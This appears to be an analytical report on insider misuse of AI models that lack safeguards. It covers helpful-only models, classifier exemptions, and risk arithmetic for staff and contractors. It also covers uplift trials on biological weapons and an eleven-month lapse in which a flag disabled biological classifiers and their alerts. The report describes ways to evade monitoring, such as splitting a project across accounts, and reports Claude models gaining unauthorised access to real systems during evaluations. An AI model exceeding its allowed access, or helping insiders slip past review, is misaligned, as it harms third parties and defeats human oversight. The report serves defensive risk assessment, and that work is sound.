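# Staff and contractors with access to AI models without safeguards: the insider as a misuse threat

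## Who can use AI models without their safeguards?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI release large AI models to the public with safeguards. Safeguards are everything that stops a model from helping with harm: refusals learned in training, filters that read the conversation, checks on who holds an account, and the logging and review behind all of these. Some employees, contractors, outside testers, and customers with special arrangements can use versions that lack some of these safeguards. They all count as insiders because the developer, or a vendor it hired, gave them access. Insider misuse is when one of them uses such a model to cause harm, for instance by having it help plan a biological weapon or a break-in to a computer network.

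### The layers, and why developers take them off

The innermost layer of safeguards is training the model to refuse harmful requests. This layer is weak on its own. In its February 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment across all its models, Anthropic acknowledged that widely known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals, work on most current models. The company therefore adds blocking classifiers to its more capable models. These are separate systems that read inputs and outputs in real time and block those flagged as involving information someone would need to make a chemical or biological weapon. The next layer is account checks and usage rules. The outermost layer is logging and review, which don't block requests but let the developer find the person afterwards.

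These layers can be removed separately, so "without safeguards" means little unless somebody lists which ones are missing. The same is true of the term *unmitigated model*, which is a model in use with some or all of its safeguards missing or switched off. A *helpful-only model* lacks the innermost layer, because either its training taught it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, or a developer has since trained most of the refusals away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes the helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards". This most likely refers to the model itself and leaves open whether anybody logs the conversations. A *pre-release model* is in use inside the developer or with partners before, or without, public release. It may refuse as reliably as any public product, but it can do things no public product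 can do yet.

Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026. When the company tested the reduced-refusal version, it saw almost no overt refusals, even where the standing instructions told the model to refuse. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights.

Developers make helpful-only models mostly to measure what a model can do. If a model declines a question about virology, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered, and the developer wants to know the most that a thief, or someone with a very good jailbreak, could get from it. Developers also use them to build and test safeguards. Helpful-only models write the examples of dangerous text that classifiers learn from, and they play knowledgeable malicious users in automated tests of other models. Anthropic adds that it does not generally use these versions for coding or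 everyday advice, so a typical employee's daily assistant is not a helpful-only one. Customers with legitimate work in virology or network defence also have a reason to use a model without its classifiers, which would keep interrupting them.

### The groups

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes levels of access that greatly affect what a bad actor could do. Inference access means sending prompts and reading answers. Fine-tuning access lets a person train the model further and so change what it will do. Access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, lets a person copy it and run it elsewhere. Inference access also differs in practice between chatting with the model and running it as an agent, which means letting it carry out long tasks with tools such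 as a code interpreter or a web browser.

| Group | What they can typically do | Safeguards missing | Who vets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and security staff | Chat, run agents, fine-tune; some can reach weights | Up to all of them in the model, refusals included | The developer, as employer |
| Employees doing ordinary work | Chat, run agents on pre-release models | Usually not the refusals; controls around the model may be weaker than in the public product | The developer, as employer |
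| Contractors on human feedback platforms | Chat, rate answers | Biological classifiers, in the documented case (to April 2026) | Outside vendors |
| Hired red-teamers | Long conversations in a dangerous field | Refusals, in some sessions | The developer or the firm that employs them |
| Outside evaluators and government institutes | Run agents in their own test environments | Safeguards for the field under test, such as cyber | The developer picks the organisation, which picks the people |
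| Participants in uplift trials | Chat, for a set task and period | Safeguards against biological misuse | Whoever runs the trial |
| Exempted customers and partners | Chat and run agents in their own work | Blocking classifiers, sometimes refusals as well | The developer, the customer, or a government clearance office |

In the last column, the vetting of red-teamers, evaluators and trial participants is inferred from who organised the work. Nearly all the detail is about one developer, Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

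**Research and security staff** have the deepest access because they produce the helpful-only version and run the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It did not say how many remain.

**Employees doing ordinary work** are a much larger group, and their access is easy to overlook because nobody granted it for a dangerous purpose. They use their company's newest model to write code and documents. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than its new standard, so in August 2026 this could still happen. Outsiders can see little of this use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues,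 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and cites the International AI Safety Report's remark that very little is publicly known about it. A year later, Delaney and colleagues were still asking developers to tell regulators how many employees and contractors hold each level of access, and how many can use helpful-only versions.

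**Contractors** talk to models and rate their answers on a human feedback platform, and the developer turns the results into training data. Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among their tasks. According to The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, roughly 50,000 people had this access while the biological classifiers were off. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only grade a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors.

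**Red-teamers** try to make a model do harm to find its weak points. For one biological assessment, Anthropic had Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience converse with the standard and helpful-only versions of a model over three days. Anthropic's bug-bounty hunters do not belong in this group, because they work against the blocking classifiers, with eight set questions, and get past a safeguard only by breaking it. More than a hundred are active each month. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and can earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

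**Outside evaluators** include private testing organisations and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several such groups to test for cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber evaluators and some partners with early access get models with reduced cyber safeguards, and they often run them with their own software in their own test environments, sometimes thousands of times. After a series of accidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices: a sealed environment with no internet access by default, an attempt to escape from it before the real test begins, written limits on what the model may touch, and a monitor that ends the run if the model crosses them. These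 are sensible precautions against a model that misbehaves, but none of them concerns the person who runs the test.

This group will probably grow. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose first proposal was to embed third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, as the news agency ANI reported that month in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development". Evaluators who only read documents and interview staff would not add to the misuse problem. But it is hard to see how anyone could check a developer's measurements of dangerous capability without querying the version of the model that does not refuse, and everyone given that access becomes another insider who could misuse it.

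**Participants in uplift trials** get brief access to a model without safeguards, and their assigned task is a harmful one. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with some stated alternative. In a trial that Anthropic ran, people had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. In a separate trial, PhD-level experts were asked to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus.

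**Exempted customers and partners** are the group that Anthropic documents best. One life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions from the blocking classifiers, and a few hundred other users outside government also have exemptions. Anthropic vets applicants manually, monitors how they use the model, and looks for leaked access keys. Since 19 November 2025, it has granted exemptions in large organisations to named individuals with a demonstrated need, rather than to the whole organisation. It expects to grant more exemptions over time.

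Claude Gov, a version for the US government's classified networks, has no classifier requirement, and only computing capacity limits the number of users. The only vetting is the government's own security clearances, which millions of Americans hold. Anthropic also trained this version to refuse less. In testing, it cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often than usual, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. In the system card for two later releases, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described them as a single model in two configurations, one for general use with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and the other with the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners.

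Tens of thousands of people could chat with a model that lacked one kind of filter, which is several orders of magnitude more than the handful of senior researchers one might expect. A handful is still roughly right for the deepest access. The larger figure doesn't show how many people could retrain a model or copy it.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the order in which these groups can get access to a model. Anthropic saw early in training that the model would be unusually capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced the model and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work on important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It decided against general release.

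Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to offer to everyone because, in tests, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. By then, Anthropic's own employees had been using it since February. The 24-hour review was meant to establish that the model would not damage internal systems, but a review of the model's alignment cannot show whether an employee might use it to damage other people's systems.

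Helpful-only snapshots existed alongside the version that staff used. Delaney and colleagues note, citing the system card, that participants in a virology uplift trial worked with one. At least two groups therefore had access that the public lacked, since many people could use a new model that still refused harmful requests while a smaller group could use one that did not refuse. The length of this private period varies. GPT-4 spent about six months in internal use and testing before its release. METR, an outside evaluator, had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI may have tested it for longer. Mythos Preview's private period did not end in a public release.

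### Misuse, theft, and a model acting on its own

Discussions of "insider risk" at AI companies tend to group together events that have different culprits and need different defences. Delaney and colleagues use "insider threats" for employees or contractors who misuse a model, steal it or tamper with it, and they treat a model's own misbehaviour separately. The European Union's Code of Practice for these models, which they quote, also applies the phrase to "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".

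In insider misuse, a person asks a model for help with something harmful while the model stays on the developer's systems, so the developer can in principle log the exchange, block it or end the person's access. It also matters whether refusals and classifiers are in place.

Someone who steals a model's weights puts the model beyond the developer's control. It then matters little whether the stolen copy was helpful-only, because the thief can train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore lists theft separately from the abuse of a trusted user's exemption. It believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

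The remaining case does not require a malicious person. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic later explained that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and that someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment so that it was open to the internet. As in insider misuse, an outside evaluator had access to a model without safeguards, but nobody involved had asked for an attack on those systems. Properly isolating the test environment from the internet would have prevented the incidents. Isolation offers much less protection against an evaluator who wants to carry out an attack, because the evaluator sets up the environment.

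## What changes in a misuse threat model when the bad actor already has access?

A misuse threat model describes who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what access. For a public AI model it usually starts from an outside user, who opens an account and has to get past the safeguards before the model is any use for the harm they have in mind. As arithmetic, the chain is a product of five terms:

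$$H = N \times m \times b \times u \times e$$

$N$ is the number of people with access, and $m$ is the share of them who intend serious harm. The bypass term, $b$, is the chance that such a person gets past the safeguards. Uplift, $u$, is how much the model raises the person's chance of succeeding, and $e$ is the chance that nobody detects them in time to stop them. The result, $H$, is the expected yearly number of harmful successes that would not have happened without the model.

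This is a simplification, not any particular company's method. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report formalises its model of misalignment, or harm from an AI system's own behaviour. But the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report's model of chemical and biological weapons is less formal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 million users and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people, intends serious harm. If 1 in 100 of those people gets past the safeguards, 10 remain. If the model adds one percentage point to each person's chance of success, and half of them escape detection, the expected number of extra successes is 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Nobody has good real values for most of these terms. We do know that $m$, the share who intend harm, is above zero for outsiders, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse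 of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. But a record of the cases a company caught doesn't give the share of users who intend harm, or the share who escape detection.

### Which terms change for an insider

The bypass term changes most. An insider with a helpful-only model has nothing to get past, so $b$ is about 1. It may be slightly lower because training doesn't always remove refusals completely. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version still tended to refuse or answer weakly on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful applications). A contractor whose model has no classifiers but still refuses harmful requests needs a jailbreak. Since widely known jailbreaks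 work on most current models, $b$ is probably close to 1 for a determined contractor too.

Tests on political influence campaigns separate the bypass term from the uplift term. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused to run such campaigns, so Anthropic used the helpful-only version to test whether the model could run one by itself. It fell well short of the necessary capability. Unlike an outsider, an insider with the helpful-only version would not have had to overcome refusals, but the model still could not have run a campaign alone.

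Estimating $b$ is harder for someone who lacks only some of the safeguards. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on biology assistants, points out that existing benchmarks don't identify which part of the path between user and model changed an answer. A refusal can be attributed to one filter when an earlier filter had already blocked the request. So we can't infer from the public product's refusal rate how often a contractor would succeed once the developer switches off one filter.

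The number of people who could misuse the model falls from many millions of users to a few hundred staff or some tens of thousands of contractors. Uplift may rise, because some insiders have a newer model than the public does and some can train it further. Developers also hire red-teamers and researchers for their knowledge of a dangerous field or their skill at getting good work out of a model.

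Insiders could be harder or easier to detect than outsiders. An insider may know what the developer logs, who reads the logs and which phrases trigger an alert. Insiders with a helpful-only model also leave fewer traces, because they don't need a jailbreak and so don't produce the failed attempts that make an outsider look suspicious. On the other hand, the developer or its vendor knows the insider's name, can compare conversations with assigned work, and has far fewer people to watch. Red-teamers are still difficult to monitor, because their job is to ask for dangerous things, and a malicious red-teamer's conversations might look the same as everyone else's.

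That leaves $m$, the share who intend harm. Vetting should lower $m$, by an amount that depends on how often it misses people who intend harm or flags people who don't. But $m$ could rise if people seek these jobs to get the access. Without data on either effect, the simplest assumption is that insiders intend harm at the same rate as outsiders.

On that assumption, 50,000 contractors include an average of 0.5 people who intend harm and face no barrier, compared with the 10 outsiders who got past the safeguards in the invented example. The public is still the larger source by a factor of 20. But if the developer improves its public classifiers until only 1 in 10,000 malicious outsiders gets through, the outside figure falls to 0.1. The contractor figure stays at 0.5, which makes contractors the larger source by a factor of five. The two groups are equal when 1 in 2,000 malicious outsiders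 gets through. As public safeguards improve, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from people who don't face them.

### A worked example

The chance that a group contains at least one person who intends harm is

$$P = 1 - (1 - m)^N$$

If 1 person in 100,000 intends harm, any given person is harmless with probability 0.99999. The chance that all of 200 staff are harmless is 0.99999²⁰⁰, or about 0.998, so the chance of at least one bad actor is about 0.2%. For 50,000 contractors, the chance that all are harmless falls to about 0.61, and the chance of at least one bad actor rises to about 39%. All these inputs are invented, although 50,000 is roughly the number of contractors in the case The Next Web reported.

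| Share who intend harm (invented) | At least one among 200 staff | At least one among 50,000 contractors | At least one among 50,000 whom nobody detects, if detection catches 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 39% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 99% | 39% |

The 39% is the chance that such a person exists, and the chance of an attack is much lower. With the earlier assumptions (one percentage point of uplift, half escaping detection), the contractors would add 0.0025 successful attacks a year, or one every 400 years. If the person were skilled enough for the model to add 20 points, the figure would be 0.05 a year, the same as for the whole public in the first example.

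The table also shows that little can be concluded without knowing the rate of bad actors. As the rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the probability for the contractors rises from 5% to near certainty, while for 200 staff it never exceeds 2%. Catching nine bad actors in ten has the same effect as a tenfold lower rate. This is useful because a developer can improve and test its monitoring but can do little to measure how many of its contractors wish to kill people. Detection has to come in time, though. A log that somebody reads a year later may help the police, but the calculation still counts that bad actor as undetected.

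The formula assumes that each person's chance of being a bad actor is independent of everyone else's, which isn't true if bad actors are recruited together. Suppose they arrive in groups of five, because one contractor brings in friends or a vendor hires through a network that a criminal organisation has entered. If the average number of bad actors among the 50,000 stays at 0.5, the chance of having any falls from 39% to about 10%. But if there are any, there are at least five, and they can split a suspicious project among their accounts so that no single account looks odd.

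Targeted infiltration is a bigger problem for the formula, because its likelihood hardly depends on the size of the group. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 2.5% chance in a given year of placing someone in whichever group it chooses. That would raise the total chance from 39% to 41% among the contractors, but from 0.2% to 2.7% among the 200 staff, more than a tenfold rise. The service would presumably choose the staff, who have deeper access. The low figure for small groups therefore applies only to people who turn bad on their own.

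Uncertainty about the rate also affects everyone at once. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one bad contractor is about 52%, the average of the chances at those two rates. Averaging the rates before applying the formula wrongly gives about 92%.

### What a test of a helpful-only model can settle

Developers test helpful-only models with thieves and jailbreakers in mind, but the results also apply to insiders, who get the same help from the same version. In terms of the product, such a test sets $b$ to 1 and measures the uplift, $u$. If $u is close to zero, so is the whole product, however many people have access and whatever they intend. This is a good argument, but only for as long as the measured uplift stays close to zero.

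If a test shows that a model clearly provides uplift, the insider risk still depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them are malicious, and whether anyone would notice misuse. The test doesn't measure any of these. Two companies could publish identical results even if one had given the model to ten people in a monitored room and the other had given it to 50,000 people through outside vendors.

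The test's estimate of the limit on uplift depends on the people who run it, and it can be too low or too high. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated a ceiling by reporting the highest score on each automated evaluation across several versions of the model. Participants in the human trials had 16 hours, but an insider might have months, and one who can fine-tune the model could make it more capable than the version the testers saw. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, notes that the software around a model can also raise its capability above that of the bare model. The estimate could be too high because, as Anthropic pointed out in the Mythos 5 card, it had not validated the model's biological designs in a laboratory, and AI systems tend to do worse in real settings than on well-specified tests.

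### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues analyse the insider problem using three factors from forthcoming work by METR. Means are the capabilities needed to cause harm, including the ability to do it covertly. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to act undetected, given the access controls and monitoring in place. Harm requires all three, so a developer should make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) that addresses each factor and still holds if the evidence on one of them turns out to be wrong.

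The scheme fits the product fairly well. Motive corresponds to $m$ and opportunity mostly to $e$. Means combines the person's own skills with uplift. It also includes the bypass term, because Delaney and colleagues treat weak jailbreak resistance as increasing an insider's means. The number of people has a smaller role in the scheme than in the product. The guide asks developers to report counts, but only as one indicator among many under opportunity, and three factors that are each simply present or absent would give the same result for 200 people as for 50,000.

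They also claim that safety arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to erode, because models improve. The influence-campaign tests support this. In July 2026, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed for an autonomous campaign. In September, the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores were too close to the top to tell models apart) and used simulated targets instead of people. The two models belong to different product lines, so the results don't show a clean trend, but lack of capability is a weaker safety argument for the September model than for the July one.

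Delaney and colleagues propose marginal risk as the standard. A developer should argue that internal use does not pose meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already do, but need not show that it carries no risk. This seems the right standard for an insider, because somebody who could get the same help from a free model at home gains nothing from misusing the one at work and is more likely to be caught.

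James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, observes that marginal-risk results can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The recent trials have this problem. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic measured uplift relative to the tools of 2023, and a study from Amazon compared its model with a traditional search engine. Neither comparison shows what an insider in 2026 gains over the public, because the public has had much better models than the 2023 ones for some time and isn't limited to search engines.

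An insider's access should be compared with the best help the same person could get without the job. That includes jailbroken public models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and train to stop refusing. James Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If so, much of what a pre-release model adds today will be freely available within about a year, and the insider's advantage is temporary. But companies keep training new models, so insiders as a group always have a head start.

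The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared a pre-launch version of the Beam model with Kimi K3, a public model. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model and without knowing which one it was. The Beam group scored lower overall, with fewer plans scoring above zero and a worse best plan. The developer noted the small sample and a significant outlier, and concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish even that, because it had no group working without a model. It is still relevant to marginal risk, since Beam showed no sign of adding to what Kimi K3 already offers, but it tested only novices.

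### What the trials with novices found

The most careful evidence on means comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised laboratory trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so they had the same access as an insider as far as classifiers are concerned.

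Access to AI models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is weaker evidence against a benefit from AI than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few people finishing, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI access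 probably helps modestly with this kind of task, is unlikely to help a lot, and might hinder slightly. The trial used models from mid-2025 and left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results for four of the sets from experts with only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

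The laboratory trial probably came out differently because growing cells takes manual skill and judgement that text conveys badly, while answering a question on a screen doesn't. An insider attempting a biological attack would need laboratory work at some point, but many cyber attacks can be carried out entirely on a computer. For those attacks, the insider wouldn't face the obstacle that stopped nearly everyone in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and a model that can do the work itself could supply most of the skill.

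In the on-screen study, nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards. If outsiders can already do that, their bypass term is also close to 1, and the insider's advantage is smaller. But these self-reports about information with legitimate uses don't show that a public model's classifiers would allow an explicit request for help with a weapon.

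A model can give expert-level instructions yet provide little uplift if people can make similar plans without it. In the Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another never used it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated instructions in some model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks.

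Gupta and colleagues' distinction between creating a plan and improving one would be useful for studying insiders, because a knowledgeable person who turns malicious may already have a plan and want help with its weak parts. But they deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill. Participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

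### Do trials on novices tell us about an expert red-teamer?

The trial by Hong and colleagues is not much of a guide to how far AI would help an insider who is already an expert. They suggest that an expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and fit a suggestion into work they already understand, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped participants grow cells, but 84% of them scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the trial included almost no experienced people. The review article on biosecurity similarly suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, that experts in neighbouring fields can bridge gaps in their knowledge, and that experts in the field itself gain mostly speed, breadth and help when something goes wrong.

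The participants in Anthropic's trials were more like the people in question. In the virology trial with the helpful-only Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, averaged 6.6. Anthropic's threshold for notable performance was fewer than 1.8, well below both averages. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol in each group had two critical failures.

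The gap between 4.3 and 6.6 failures is about as close as any published trial comes to measuring the marginal value of insider access at that time, because it compares a helpful-only model that the public couldn't use with a model that it could. The improvement is real, but every plan was still unworkable. The samples are also small, and the averages are noisy enough that the older Claude Opus 4.5 did better than its successor in an earlier trial, with 5.6 failures, although participants in that trial had an extra day in which to use their 16 hours. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times as an agent, without a human participant. These runs averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the biologists managed with it. On this task, then, a PhD seems to have added little to what the model could write by itself, and a less qualified insider might have produced a plan of similar quality.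 However, Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be far from a working result.

By June 2026 the company was more worried. It judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It wrote that the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. This assessment covers the model without the biology classifiers used in its public version, Claude Fable 5.

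One piece of evidence for it was an exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. The aim was beneficial, and Anthropic used the finished model, not the helpful-only one. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with someone skilled at using AI models and had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six pairs, the ranking could easily be luck, but the time saved is harder to dismiss as luck.

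Participants did less well in the trial with a harmful aim, which did use a helpful-only version. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of AI models, reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps when examined closely.

The cards' findings seem to conflict on who benefits. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview found that the model helps most where the user knows least, though one of them cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field. In the chemistry results for Mythos 5, however, the model provided more to users with more expertise. Both findings can be true, because uplift can be measured as a ratio or as a difference. In an invented example, a novice's chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and an expert's from 30% to 40%. The novice's chance is now five times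 as high, while the expert's has grown by only a third. But the expert has gained ten percentage points and the novice only 0.4, and the product at the start of this section uses the difference. A trial that finds a large ratio for novices, or a small one for experts, can therefore lead a threat modeler to focus on the wrong person.

Expertise and repeated attempts are another reason to expect more from a malicious red-teamer than from a trial participant. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes substantial scientific expertise, substantial experience with AI models and, often, repeated attempts. It gives this as a reason to discount its worrying test results, which is fair for the general public. But a hired red-teamer is likely to have both kinds of expertise and makes repeated attempts as part of the job.

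A lone red-teamer has access to the model but probably lacks the other things an attack requires. James Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A red-teamer might score high on knowledge and technique but have no laboratory, money or accomplices. Access to the model is not one of the six attributes, which makes sense for the open-weight models his taxonomy mainly covers, since everybody has the same access to those. For a closed model, access has to be a seventh attribute.

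Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5 is with well-resourced teams. A single employee or contractor is not such a team, but Delaney and colleagues point out that insiders may work with foreign governments or criminal organisations, which have resources and may lack only the model. Such a team wouldn't need to place its own biologist inside a developer, because one person with ordinary chat access could pass the team's questions to the model and send back the answers. The bypass term would then be about 1 for everyone on the team.

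## What happened when contractors reached models without safeguards?

From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who helped train Claude could use it without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not intended this. Most of the public information about the lapse comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The report also describes a smaller breach, in which a few contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work.

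### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, so the human feedback platforms had gone without them from the start. The Next Web traces the failure to a flag, a marker on a request that changes how the system handles it. Anthropic meant the flag for internal use only, but the contractors' requests carried it. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. It also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so reviewers received no alerts.

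The flag turned off alerts as well as blocking, which probably delayed the discovery of the lapse by a long time. Red-teamers on the platforms asked about biological weapons as part of their work, and a log full of alerts about unblocked answers would have raised questions. The platforms produced no alerts, which is also what you'd see if nobody was misusing them. The conversations survived as raw transcripts, which made a later review possible.

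The roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges. Apart from any refusals the models had learned in training, which presumably stayed in place, the main barrier was the vendors' hiring process. Anthropic conceded that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for help with known chemical or biological weapons, not novel ones, which it expects to require a better-resourced group. A footnote says that before April 2026 a CB-1 threat actor could probably have got a job at one of Anthropic's vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

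Anthropic had already planned in October 2024 to use vetting to compensate for any safeguard it relaxed for a partner, and the plan remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). According to a later summary by Anthropic, before the company exempts a user from the classifiers, it checks by hand whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects information. The contractors had the same exemption by accident, and Anthropic hadn't vetted them.

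### The review of the transcripts

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the problem only after publishing its February risk report. The company then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had typed on the platforms during the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises.

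Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations and no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors who might have asked openly for help with a weapon. Sonnet 5 would probably have flagged such a request, and staff read every flagged conversation in this group, so there was no sampling error. It is weaker evidence about careful people. Sonnet 5 looked only at the human side of each conversation, and when someone splits a project into innocent-looking questions, the answers reveal more than the questions do. How reassuring the result is depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses such cases, which Anthropic could measure by planting transcripts that experts had written to look harmless. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading from the security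 blog ai.rud.is, the review covered only retained transcripts, so it couldn't include anything Anthropic had deleted.

The red-teaming transcripts are the bigger weakness. There were 378 of them among the flagged transcripts (440 minus 62), and staff read 30. If $k$ of the 378 were malicious, the chance that a random sample of 30 would include none of them is

$$P = \binom{378-k}{30} \bigg/ \binom{378}{30}$$

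| Malicious transcripts among the 378 | Share | Chance that the 30 include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 92% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 66% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 43% |
| 34 | 9% | 5% |

Even with no malicious transcripts in the sample of 30, up to about 9% of the 378 flagged transcripts could have been malicious by the usual 95% standard. This assumes that staff drew the sample from the flagged transcripts. If they drew it from all red-teaming work, including conversations that Sonnet 5 hadn't flagged, it is even weaker evidence about the flagged ones.

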